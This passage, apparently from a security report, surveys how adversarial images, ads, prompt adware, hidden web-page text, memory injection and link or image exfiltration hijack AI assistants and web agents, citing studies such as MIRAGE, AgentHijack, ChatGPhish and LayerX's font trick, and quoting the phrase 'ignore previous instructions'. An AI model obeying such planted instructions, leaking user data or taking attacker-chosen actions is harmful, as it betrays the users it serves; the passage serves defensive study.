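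The paper's full title includes the word "delivery", but the experiments didn't test delivery through an advertising platform. The researchers copied the formats of Google's display advertisements and used their own software to insert the advertisements into the browser. They didn't buy space or submit anything for review. A platform might well reject a fake close button, although AdLens found that Google had let through advertisements that imitated system windows.

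*AdInject* also tested only the text of advertisements. It left out images because of their complexity, so its results don't show whether a doctored picture would work. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table and could have quite different click rates.

### An attack inside the advertising image

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested image attacks by an advertiser or merchant who controls one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trustworthy website. The attacker cannot change the site's own buttons, the page's code or the agent's instructions. The picture would fill about a tenth of a standard frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels.

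The picture has to make the agent take a specific wrong action, such as clicking a button that benefits the advertiser. The researchers alter the picture so that the agent is more likely to produce the words for that action, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did for a planted reply. An image generator rebuilds the original picture with small changes that help the attack. The method then adds fine changes to the darkest areas, where people are less likely to see them.

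The researchers explain the effect of such a small picture through attention. In simplified form, the model combines what it sees like this:

combined view = Σ wᵢvᵢ (rest of the page) + Σ wⱼvⱼ (advertisement)

Each v holds information about one patch of the screenshot, and each w is the weight the model gives that patch. Because the weights add up to one, an advertisement that raises the weights of its own patches lowers the total weight of the rest of the page. The advertisement can then dominate the result even though it covers a small area.

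Dai and colleagues tested the attack on 163 recorded tasks from 137 websites. SeeAct, the main agent in the tests, first describes its next action in words and then chooses the button or menu to act on. The researchers ran SeeAct with four open models and counted how often the attack controlled each of these two steps.

| Agent and model | Description of the action | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
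| SeeAct, Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4-Multimodal | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 98.5% |

OpenClaw decides in a single stage, so there is only one figure for it. Instructions written in the same region controlled SeeAct's final action at most 27% of the time and OpenClaw's at most 44%. Chen and colleagues found visible text more effective than computed perturbations, but their perturbations had to transfer from other models, whereas the attacker in *MIRAGE* has white-box access to the target. The written instructions in *MIRAGE* were also simpler than Chen and colleagues' optimised line.

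Thirty people looked at pairs of screenshots, one doctored by *MIRAGE* and one by another method, and picked the one they thought was malicious. They picked the *MIRAGE* screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons. (The paper's text gives the total as eight, which is the number for only one of the five rival methods.) This is good evidence that *MIRAGE* looks less suspicious than the other attacks, but the study did not test whether people would find it suspicious beside a genuine advertisement.

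Preparing one picture took about an hour on average in the LLaVA tests. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the need for white-box access limits the attack against closed models. They also calculated each picture's effect within a screenshot of the surrounding page, but an advertiser rarely knows what will surround an advertisement or what an agent's user has asked for, so the success rates probably overstate the attack's effectiveness. The tests used saved screenshots, and no advertising network reviewed or recompressed the pictures.

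An advertiser with no plan to steal money might still want to use such an attack against a competitor, since the shopper would have no bad purchase to complain about. Rijo reports that in the StakeBench tests of shopping agents, an attack could put a competing seller at a disadvantage even when the shopper received an acceptable recommendation.

### Prompt adware

Advertising can also enter an AI tool through the tool's own instructions. *Prompt Adware* (2026), published in November by the security company Check Point, warns that hidden instructions can alter an AI agent's behaviour. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes the case that Check Point investigated.

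Haiou is a bundle of files for jailbreaking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People install it hoping to remove Codex's restrictions, but it also changes the instructions that Codex applies to all its work, and the change persists between sessions. An ordinary greeting can then make Codex promote a particular AI gateway, a service that passes requests to AI models. Unlike older adware, which runs as a program, Haiou advertises through sentences in a settings file, which security software may not recognise as suspicious.

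Drimel found no sign that the gateway was malicious or that Haiou stole data. Haiou's developer had also experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in Check Point's tests Claude Code identified the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Drimel warns that the same method could bias technical advice or recommendations without an obvious advertisement. The concern is reasonable, but Check Point did not observe this.

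Prompt adware comes from tampered files that the user installs and, despite its name, involves no advertising network or hostile picture. Codex is also an agent with settings on the user's computer, so Ruth could not get prompt adware by looking at a banner or uploading a chart. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft investigated are closer to her situation, because they need only a click. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that the most aggressive ones tried to store whole sales pitches, including product features, in an assistant's memory.

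### Advertisements inside an assistant

A company that runs a chatbot can also sell advertising space in it. If separate software chose a labelled fungicide advertisement and displayed it below the model's reply to Ruth, outside the reply itself, it would differ from a planted recommendation. The advertiser's words and picture would never enter the model's input, so they couldn't influence what it wrote about her tomatoes.

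A label alone gives weaker protection. If the company placed the advertisement in the model's input and asked the model to mention it, a border or the word "sponsored" might show Ruth whose message it was, but the model could still blend the sales pitch into its advice. A sales pitch stored in memory is worse because it can influence an answer that has no label.

Ruth may want to know who paid for the advertisement, why she is seeing it and whether the fungicide works. The best place to look for the first two answers is the application's controls, which are similar to the three-dot menu beside a Google advertisement. The chatbot may have no information about who paid, or even about whether an advertisement is on the screen. Its assurance that no advertiser has influenced its advice is also weak evidence, because a model following a planted instruction could produce the same assurance.

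When Ruth asks whether the fungicide works, the application may send the advertisement to the model so that it can answer her, which would make the advertiser's material part of the input. A button for asking about an advertisement would then remove the attacker's hardest step, which is getting Ruth to save or upload the material. Hostile images could reach the model this way if the application sends the picture itself, but not if it sends only a product name. A provider could reduce the risk by sending only a short description that it had written or checked.

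### A million views

A simple calculation shows how few people an advertisement might bring to the point of asking a chatbot about a chart. These inputs are invented. The advertisement gets 1,000,000 views, 0.1% of viewers visit the landing page, and 1% of those visitors ask an assistant about the chart:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 queries

If p is the chance that the payload works once the chart is in the chatbot, the attacker can expect 10 × p steered answers. The table uses rates from the image experiments described earlier as values of p.

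| Payload success rate | Basis for the rate | Steered answers per million views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Liu and Lao, near-verbatim delivery | 0.003 |
| 18% | Chen and colleagues, highest rate for earlier text methods | 1.8 |
| 47% | Chen and colleagues, lowest rate for their own method on tool commands | 4.7 |
| 64% | Nagaraja and colleagues, best configuration | 6.4 |
| 100% | A perfect payload | 10 |

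The experiments used different models and definitions of success, so the rows don't rank the methods. They do show that the step that matters most depends on how well the payload works. With a payload as weak as the one in the first row, the attacker would need about 333 million views for one steered answer, and a better payload would help most. If the payload already works 47% of the time, a perfect one would only about double the number of steered answers, while persuading 10% of visitors to ask an assistant, instead of 1%, would multiply it by ten.

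An attacker whose advertisement has brought 1,000 people to a page could instead show them a fake shop, without involving a chatbot. At a 47% success rate, the chart produces 4.7 steered answers from those visitors. A fake shop that deceived five of them would therefore deceive more people than the chart, even if everyone who received a steered answer believed it. The chart might still be useful alongside the shop, or for a claim that people would believe only from their assistant.

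If the banner itself is the hostile image, nobody has to visit the landing page. The attacker would get the same ten queries if one viewer in 100,000 took a screenshot of the banner and asked an assistant about it. Viewers may be more likely to do this with a suspicious-looking bargain than with a tomato banner, but no one has measured either rate.

Web agents change the calculation more, because an advertisement can reach them without their users asking about it. If one view in a thousand came from an agent, which is another invented figure, the advertisement would reach 1,000 agents. About 216 of them would click at the 21.57% rate that Wang and colleagues measured for UI-TARS on browser tasks, the lowest rate in their main tests. The attacker would still have to get an advertisement with a fake close button through review, and then turn the clicks into harm on the next page.

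## Compromised and attacker-owned web pages

The doctored chart has to be on the page when Ruth arrives, whether she follows an advertisement or a search result. The attacker may own the site, have broken into someone else's, or have used a public upload form. The attacker's control over the file and Ruth's reasons for trusting it differ in each case.

### Three degrees of control

Attackers who own a site can publish any picture or recording without another company's software shrinking or recompressing it. They can also arrange the page around the file and hide text in the code. The material stays online until they remove it or a hosting company shuts the site down.

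A new site has no reputation, so the attacker has to rely on that of an established one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns on the live web. One used a fake version of DeBank, a cryptocurrency-tracking service. The fake site had a similar address, and the data it supplied for search engines named the real company's site as the publisher. In the other campaign, ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub linked to the attacker's pages.

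A break-in gives the attacker a real site's address, readers and place in search results. An intruder with full control can replace a gardening society's blight chart with a doctored copy under the same file name, and the page will look unchanged. An intruder who has stolen only one author's password may be able to upload pictures but not edit the code. In either case, the doctored chart stays up until the owner notices it or happens to replace it. A malware scanner may well miss it, because the file is an ordinary image.

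An attacker doesn't have to break into a site that accepts contributions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only post comments, reviews or forum messages, buy advertisements, or edit shared documents. The site controls which files it accepts and often resizes pictures or converts recordings. Moderators may delete a post within minutes or leave it up for years. Ruth knows that strangers write the comments, but she may mistake a seller's product photograph for the shop's own. A web agent may not distinguish even the comments from the site's own content, because it collects the whole page as input.

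In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied who plants written instructions for AI models in web pages. They confirmed 12,075 such instructions in a large archive of web pages and attributed 80.6% to the site's operator. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The study has no category for break-ins, so instructions planted by an intruder would probably count as the operator's, and the results cannot show how often attackers use hacked sites.

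### A clean check and a different file

A web page normally contains the addresses of its images, not the images. The browser requests each address, and the server returns whatever file its owner has put there. Suppose a gardening forum lets members embed pictures from other sites. On Monday, a moderator approves an attacker's post containing a harmless chart. On Tuesday, the attacker replaces the chart on their own server with a doctored version, and the approved post now displays it.

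The server can also send different files to different visitors. It might send the clean chart to a security company's network and the doctored chart to home connections, or send the doctored chart to only one visitor in fifty. Ordinary sites also vary their files, for instance by sending smaller pictures to phones, so a difference between two copies doesn't prove an attack.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real web page that changed after loading. The page advertised military glasses at a false discount and contained hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements. A script waited before decoding some of these instructions, so they appeared only after the first security scans had finished. The delayed change was to text, and the article does not describe anyone swapping a picture.

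The forum could prevent the Tuesday swap by copying the picture to its own server during the review and showing everyone that copy, though an intruder on the server could still replace the copy. Ruth would do better to check the file on her computer than to give the page's address to an online scanner, which would download its own copy. An isolated chatbot at least processes the file she uploads, and the attacker cannot replace that file afterwards.

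### Saving, screenshots and compression

If Ruth saves the chart, she usually gets the same file her browser received, including any data embedded in it. A screenshot captures only the colours on her screen, at the size the browser displayed them.

Her phone, the website or the chatbot service may also compress the picture. The common JPEG format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It stores the strength of each pattern, c, only to the nearest multiple of a step, q:

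restored strength = q × round(c / q)

The rounding steps are larger for fine patterns, because people barely notice when those change. Suppose an attacker adds 8 to the strength of a pattern that was at zero. A step of 10 rounds the strength up to 10, while a step of 60 rounds it back down to zero and removes the attacker's change.

Experiments fit this account. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), researchers altered pictures of cats so that an image classifier took them for dogs, then compressed them as a website might on upload. With two of the methods, very few of the compressed pictures still fooled the classifier. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting people's photographs from deepfake software, puts its changes into coarse and medium patterns. Much of the structure of these patterns remained at a JPEG quality of 75, which the researchers use to represent social media,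 and at the harsher setting of 50.

A simulated screenshot doesn't necessarily remove a perturbation either. A second paper titled *MIRAGE* (2026), unrelated to Dai and colleagues' attack on web agents, alters photographs so that AI editing services wrongly refuse to edit them. The researchers resized 48 protected photographs, blurred them slightly and compressed them to imitate a screenshot. They also cropped them as a social media preview would. The protection survived most of these changes. It was weakest when the photographs were cropped before use with the GPT-Image editor, but it still worked 72% of the time. A refusal is a much simpler result than a chosen web address, though, and none of these three experiments tested whether a perturbation that produces an exact sentence could survive the same treatment.

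Readable text survives compression better. Chen and colleagues re-encoded their one-line attack images as JPEGs of much lower quality, and the attack still succeeded between 21% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. They had not designed the images to withstand compression, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Ruth would remove the text if she cropped the picture to a single leaf, because the line is at the top.

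| Hidden content | In a saved image file | In a screenshot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments or off-screen text in the page's code | No | No | How browsers display pages |
| Readable text in the picture | Yes | Yes, unless cropped out | Compression tests by Chen and colleagues |
| Very faint text in the picture | Yes | Often, though compression may erase it | Inference |
| Text that appears only when the picture shrinks | Yes | Probably not | Inference from how resizing works |
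| Perturbation | Yes | Depends on how the attacker made it | Tests with other goals |

### When the assistant captures the page

A browser assistant or web agent may work from a page's code, a screenshot, or both. Using both helps an agent understand more pages, but Shapira and colleagues point out that it also gives an attacker more ways in, because the payload can be in the code or in an image.

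Shapira and colleagues tested four agents available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's Operator. They used text or pictures of text, depending on what each agent could process, and presented the hostile instruction as help with the user's task, such as a system note recommending another page for "a more complete analysis". Success rates ranged from 80% to 100% across kinds of harm that included leaking passwords and turning on a camera. These agents have since been changed or replaced.

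*WAInjectBench* (2025), a collection for testing attack detectors, shows why the difference between code and screenshot matters. It contains screenshots of web pages with written attacks inserted. It excludes one kind of attack, which used text without an explicit instruction, because such text left the screenshots unchanged. Placing each explicit instruction at eight positions on a page produced 496 hostile screenshots. The collection also includes 298 pictures with computed perturbations as separate files and, for all but 15 of them, screenshots of whole pages that contained them. A detector that examines only the separate files gets different input from a screenshot-based agent.

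### AgentHijack

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) followed a doctored image from a web page to its effects on a computer. They studied computer-use agents, which control a whole desktop and not just a browser. The attacker controls one image region of 700 by 500 pixels on a page that the agent visits during a harmless task. The researchers computed a change to the image that makes the model produce a command, although the image itself contains no written one. They limited the change to about 32 steps on the 255-step colour scale, twice the limit in Liu and Lao's *VisInject*.

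They tried 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private login key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. They combined each goal with two pages and four harmless tasks, which made 120 cases for each of five small open models. One page was on GitHub's public hosting service, and the other was a local imitation of the Chinese programming site CSDN. For each model, they measured whether it produced the attacker's text, whether the agent's software recognised that text as the intended action, and whether the action changed the computer.

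| Model | Produced the text | Recognised as the action | Changed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time but never did damage, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Measured by text alone, it would be the most vulnerable of the five models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, and without it the overall success rate falls to about 11%. In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for.

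Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the browser, which can crop, compress or shift the image when it displays the page. Position mattered most in their controls. The image produced the wanted text in 11 of 12 trials when it was in the position they had prepared it for, and in none of 96 trials when they moved it to eight nearby positions.

That is a severe limit for an attacker who posts a picture on someone else's site and cannot choose where it appears. It matters less on a site the attacker owns, although a visitor's zoom setting or window size could still shift the image. If Ruth took her own screenshot, the image's position in it would probably change too.

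The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers used full access to each model to prepare a separate image for it. All four harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, so the attack only had to add a command to the agent's terminal work. The study did not include the large commercial models behind popular assistants.

### An image that can move

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) considers an attacker who controls only a product thumbnail or profile photograph on someone else's site. Many agents number the items they can click, and the model replies with something like "click 21". When the shop reorders its products, 21 may become a different product, so an image that always makes the model write "21" would then promote a competitor. The paper shows that attackers can overcome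 this problem, at least in the laboratory.

The researchers therefore rearranged the page many times while preparing the image. In simplified form, they looked for the changes that

minimise over δ:  average over arrangements r of L( model's choice on page r, attacker's label on page r )

where δ is the perturbation and L the loss, as before, and the attacker's label is whatever number the doctored item has in that arrangement. They also studied the agent's code to find which part of the reply determines the click, and concentrated on that part.

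Their method, WebMirage, made the browser carry out the attacker's action in an average of 91.9% of 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test environment, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack they tested. Part of the gap between WebMirage and AgentHijack comes from the difficulty of their goals, since choosing one product instead of another takes one plausible click, while stealing a key takes a sequence of commands. Han and colleagues had full access to the agent's code and model when preparing the images, but they report that the images also worked on other models.

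WebMirage would suit a dishonest seller on a shopping site better than someone targeting Ruth's chatbot, which has no numbered items to click.

### What researchers have found on live sites

Four investigations published in 2026 each found instructions to AI models on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles, they found instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

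Most of the instructions had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so they could not reach an assistant through a screenshot.

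Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% when given the page with its structure intact. This suggests pasting a page's bare text into a chatbot could be riskier than letting the software pass on the marked-up page.

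Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, a web archive that leaves out most social media. Each edition has two to three billion pages, and Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to sort the matches. It found pranks, harmless instructions to add useful context to AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to drive AI visitors away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google judged the attacks unsophisticated. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages.

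Press coverage in April was more dramatic. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* reasonably took the findings to mean that the problem now occurred outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as gradually filling up with traps for agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of eight pages in a million. However, keyword searches miss unusual wording, and one page near the top of the search results can reach many agents.

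Unit 42 drew on its company's security data and gave no sample size. Besides the page selling military glasses, which contained 24 injection attempts, it described 12 cases. Their aims included forcing purchases and donations, improving a job candidate's rating and making a model print "cabbage" five million times. Across its data, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled a working ad-review system.

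Zscaler tested the two campaigns on 26 models. The first used fake programming documentation with hidden text that presented buying a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. Two versions of Llama and two of Gemini paid. They ran in an agent that Zscaler had built with a payment tool and no spending limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the second campaign's fake DeBank site as genuine in one setting, but no model did when it was also given the real site for comparison.

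These results, which Zscaler calls "measurable real-world impact", came from its own sandboxed tests (Mascellino, 2026), and no real money was at stake. The wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. None of the four investigations identifies a person who lost money or data because an AI model obeyed a web page.

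The samples also overlap. Two of them come from Common Crawl, and a fake blog about running, designed to make agents buy shoes, appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

| Investigation | Material examined | Instructions found | Payloads in pictures or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus two scanning services | 15,387 | None, because they searched for text |
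| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | No count given | None described; the search used text |
| Unit 42 | The company's security data, size not given | 13 pages or sites described in detail | One page drew hidden text as pixels |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, 11 sites listed | Hidden text and data for search engines | None described |

The page selling military glasses is the exception in Unit 42's list. Its script drew some of the hidden text onto a canvas, an area where code can draw pixels, and software that reads text from images might have picked it up. The page also put instructions in the code of an SVG file, an image made from written drawing commands, but a model would find those by reading the code. The canvas and the SVG file both carried ordinary written instructions, and neither was a picture for a visitor to save and upload.

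No investigation reports finding a hostile recording, a doctored photograph or a computed perturbation on a live site. This is only weak evidence that such files are rare, because a search for phrases in text would miss an image like Ruth's chart even if a thousand sites displayed it.

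## What isolation protects, and what it does not

Web pages can change after a check and can contain text that no visitor sees, so a chatbot that never opens them looks like the safer choice. The case for cutting a chatbot off from the network has two premises:

1. An isolated chatbot fetches nothing, so an attacker on the web cannot reach it.
2. It cannot act on anything outside the conversation, so a hijacked answer does no harm.

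Isolation makes an attack on Ruth harder and limits what the attacker can gain, but neither premise is true as stated. If both were true, she could safely upload any chart she found.

### Reaching a chatbot that fetches nothing

Isolation keeps out a page's hidden comments and the advertisements beside an article, unless Ruth submits them. But Ruth still uses the web, and she can give her chatbot a hostile image or recording she finds there. Bagdasaryan and colleagues based their 2023 threat model on this route. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes a more natural lure than a disease chart. The attacker posts a doctored photograph of a striking but little-known landmark on social media. Someone who likes the photograph downloads it and asks a chatbot where the place is. The attacker can predict that question because it is the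 obvious one to ask.

Running a model on the user's own device doesn't remove the problem either. The Hacker News reports that an attack called Neural Exec, combined with a character that reverses the direction of text, got past the safeguards on Apple's local model and made it produce results the attacker had chosen. Apple fixed this in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

The first premise would be true of a chatbot that also received nothing made by strangers. Ruth could come close by typing her own questions and photographing her own plants, but she would lose the help with foreign bills and crowded charts that makes such assistants useful.

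### Harm from an answer alone

An isolated chatbot cannot spend money, install a program or vote, but the person reading its answers can. Schlarmann and Hein designed an attack that works by influencing that person. After receiving their doctored picture, the chatbot answers normally until the user raises a subject the attacker has chosen, such as which shares to buy, and then it gives the attacker's advice.

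Unlike dialog poisoning, this attack puts no telltale remark in the first reply. It relies on the picture staying in the model's input throughout the conversation. In simplified form, the researchers looked for the changes that

maximise over δ:  log P( normal answer | first question, image + δ ) + log P( planted advice | conversation so far, trigger question, image + δ )

where δ is the perturbation, as before. The left-hand part rewards an ordinary answer to the opening question, so that the user sees nothing odd. The rest rewards the planted advice once the chosen subject comes up. The attacker can't know how long the user will chat before that happens, so the researchers varied the length of the conversation while preparing each picture. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, half the limit in Liu and Lao's *VisInject*.

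The researchers tried to make three open models with seven or eight billion parameters recommend four things: a Motorola phone, a non-existent Apple car, a political party and shares in the retailer GameStop. An attempt counted as a success only if the advice appeared in answer to the right question and nowhere earlier. The researchers prepared the pictures using conversations of up to eight turns, but report that the attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns and when they reworded the questions.

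The GameStop example needs no link, website or stolen data. An attacker who already owned the stock would profit if enough people bought it, and none of the buyers would have a reason to suspect a photograph they had asked about an hour before. However, the researchers had full access to the models. They also report success on modified versions of those models, but that is weak evidence that the attack would work on the closed models behind the leading chatbots. They measured what the models wrote, not whether people would follow the advice.

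Criminals evidently expect people to trust what they find in a familiar chatbot. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress uncovered. The attackers used ChatGPT's feature for building custom chatbots to publish one called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. It sent users to a ClickFix page, whose command could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone. The attackers built this chatbot themselves rather than hijacking an honest one, but the last step would be the same for a user who believed a hijacked chatbot's answer.

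Isolation protects whatever the attacker could otherwise take or control directly. The attacker cannot read Ruth's conversation, empty her calendar or find out whether the payload worked. Every harmful act also has to go through Ruth, who may refuse.

### One image, five assistants

These protections can disappear as a provider adds ordinary features. Suppose Ruth tells five assistants that she will be away from 14 August, then gives each the same doctored chart, and the payload steers the model each time. One assistant is offline and displays plain text. Each of the other four has the same setup plus one feature.

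| Assistant | What the attacker can gain | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, plain text | A false answer | Ruth believes it and acts |
| With clickable links | An easier path to the attacker's site, and possibly details from the conversation | Ruth clicks |
| With automatically loaded remote images | Her IP address, the time of the reply and possibly details from the conversation | Her browser displays the reply |
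| With memory | Influence over later conversations | The assistant stores the instruction |
| With tools | Actions in the accounts and programs the tools can reach | The model issues a working command, and Ruth approves it if the assistant asks |

The comparison combines separate demonstrations, most of which used hostile text rather than images. It shows what each feature makes possible, but not how often a doctored chart would succeed.

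With plain text, Ruth has to copy the clinic's address into her browser, and she may look at it while copying. A clickable link can hide the address behind a label such as "treatment plan". It can also carry information. PromptArmor, a security company, describes attacks that make a model add private data to the end of a link. The model might add "away from 14 August" to the clinic's address, and clicking the link would then send those words to the attacker's server with the page request.

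Remote images make the click unnecessary. To display a picture from another server, Ruth's browser must request it, and the address it requests can contain the same words. Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of posts on attacks that steal data this way, calls the image version Markdown exfiltration, after the simple notation chatbots use to format their answers. Although the model itself has fetched nothing, the chat window has sent a request to another server, so the assistant as a whole is no longer isolated.

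If a provider allows only links, its assistant may need a click to leak data in its own window but still leak data without one through a messaging app. PromptArmor points out that apps such as Telegram and Slack can preview any link in a message. To build the preview, the app makes the same kind of request as a click would.

If Ruth's assistant has memory, starting a new conversation no longer frees her from a planted instruction, which Microsoft says the assistant treats as her own preference. But the cases Microsoft found came from prefilled links, so they don't show that a picture can write to an assistant's memory.

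Tools allow the most direct harm. For example, an instruction hidden in an image made Gemini CLI send out a user's calendar. An approval step helps only if users are told accurately what they are approving. The Hacker News also reports an attack called WebPromptTrap, which used hidden instructions in an article to produce an AI summary that tricked users of the BrowserOS browser into approving an authorisation request. BrowserOS's developers have since fixed the flaw.

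Features can also be riskier together than apart. An attacker who wants the private facts in an assistant's memory needs a way to send them out, and a tool that opens web pages can provide one. Willison (2026) reported in July that Claude had both features. Anthropic allowed the tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a loophole in this rule and got Claude to leak private information.

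### ChatGPhish

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, demonstrates how attackers can use links and images in a real chat window. The security company added a short instruction to the description of a software project on GitHub, opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by what looked like an OpenAI security alert about a new device on the account, Chrome on Linux in Pristina. The alert included a link to an address the researchers had chosen.

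In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code. People scan these with a phone, so they never see the address on their computer, and its blocklists and password manager don't protect them. A third version loaded an image through a link shortener, which gave the researchers the user's IP address, browser details and the time of the reply. Permiso argues that this is enough to confirm that a particular person read a particular page through ChatGPT. The attack worked equally well on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted.

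ChatGPT was not isolated in these tests. Firefox passed it the text of the page when the user asked for a summary, and the chat window then requested images from outside servers. Ruth's isolated chatbot would neither receive the page's text nor request outside images. The payload was text, and images appeared only in the reply. Permiso did not test a doctored chart that made ChatGPT write the same link, but it would presumably have the same effect, because the chat window would format the reply the same way.

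OpenAI already had a rule about loading outside addresses. According to its post *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026), ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the address is already in an independent index of the public web. An address that contains Ruth's travel dates would not be in the index. But OpenAI promises only to stop private data leaking through the address, not that a page's content is truthful, so the promise doesn't cover a fake notice.

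The tracking image is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its address was the same for everyone and contained nothing from the conversation, so it may already have been public, in which case the rule would allow it. Or the rule may not have covered this part of ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, had warned that some OpenAI developers might not apply the protection because they didn't know about it. Permiso's account doesn't settle which explanation is right.

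Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the behaviour from the details supplied. On 1 May Permiso sent a fuller report, whose title no longer included the earlier claim about cross-site scripting, a way of running an attacker's code inside a page. OpenAI's programme first marked the new report "Not Applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an existing one. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May. According to Xakep's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), a Russian news report, the researcher had asked how his finding differed from the existing report and received no answer.

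Xakep describes the flaw as unfixed at publication. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) says only that it appeared unfixed, based on the timeline rather than a new test. Neither OpenAI nor Permiso appears to have announced a fix since. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI knew of a similar problem before Permiso contacted it.

Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the work, argues in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the main problem is the chat window, which presents a stranger's text, links and images as if they were the assistant's own. He is less concerned about the model because, he says, everyone already knows that outside text can influence it.

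### A page that reads two ways

LayerX had a similar disagreement five months earlier, over an attack that used a font. A font links each character in a page's code to a shape on the screen. LayerX made one that scrambled those links, so gibberish in the code appeared to visitors as readable English. The rest of the code was harmless fan fiction about a video game, which the page shrank to one pixel and coloured to match the background.

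In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether a web page was safe. Visitors to the page saw an invitation to find a hidden extra connected with the game BioShock, and following its steps would have given an attacker remote control of their computers. An assistant that read the page's code found only fan fiction and a block of apparent nonsense. None of the assistants detected the danger, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps.

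The page contained no instruction to the model, although LayerX presents the technique as a way to inject prompts and poison AI systems. The assistants went wrong because they judged a different text from the one on the user's screen. The user saw the dangerous instructions and the model did not, whereas with a doctored chart the model may pick up something the person misses. A screenshot would probably have helped, since it would have included those instructions.

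LayerX reported the attack to seven companies:

| Company | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem | – |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it six weeks later | Relied too much on social engineering, with no significant harm identified |
| Anthropic | Closed it the same day | Social engineering and the content of model responses were out of scope |
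| OpenAI | Closed it the next day | Lacked the required impact, and such issues were out of scope |
| Perplexity | Closed it after three days | A known limitation of language models, and the user chose to run the commands |
| xAI | Closed it the next day | Problems with models were out of scope and belonged at another address |
| Dia, an AI browser | Closed it after two days | Misleading answers were out of scope unless the attack also stole data or took unauthorised actions |

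LayerX attributes the refusals to the companies' view that the attack was social engineering and therefore out of scope, but only Google, Anthropic and Perplexity mentioned social engineering in the replies it quotes. LayerX also speculates that Google may have closed the report because a fix would take too much work, but Google gave a different reason.

### Who should deal with it

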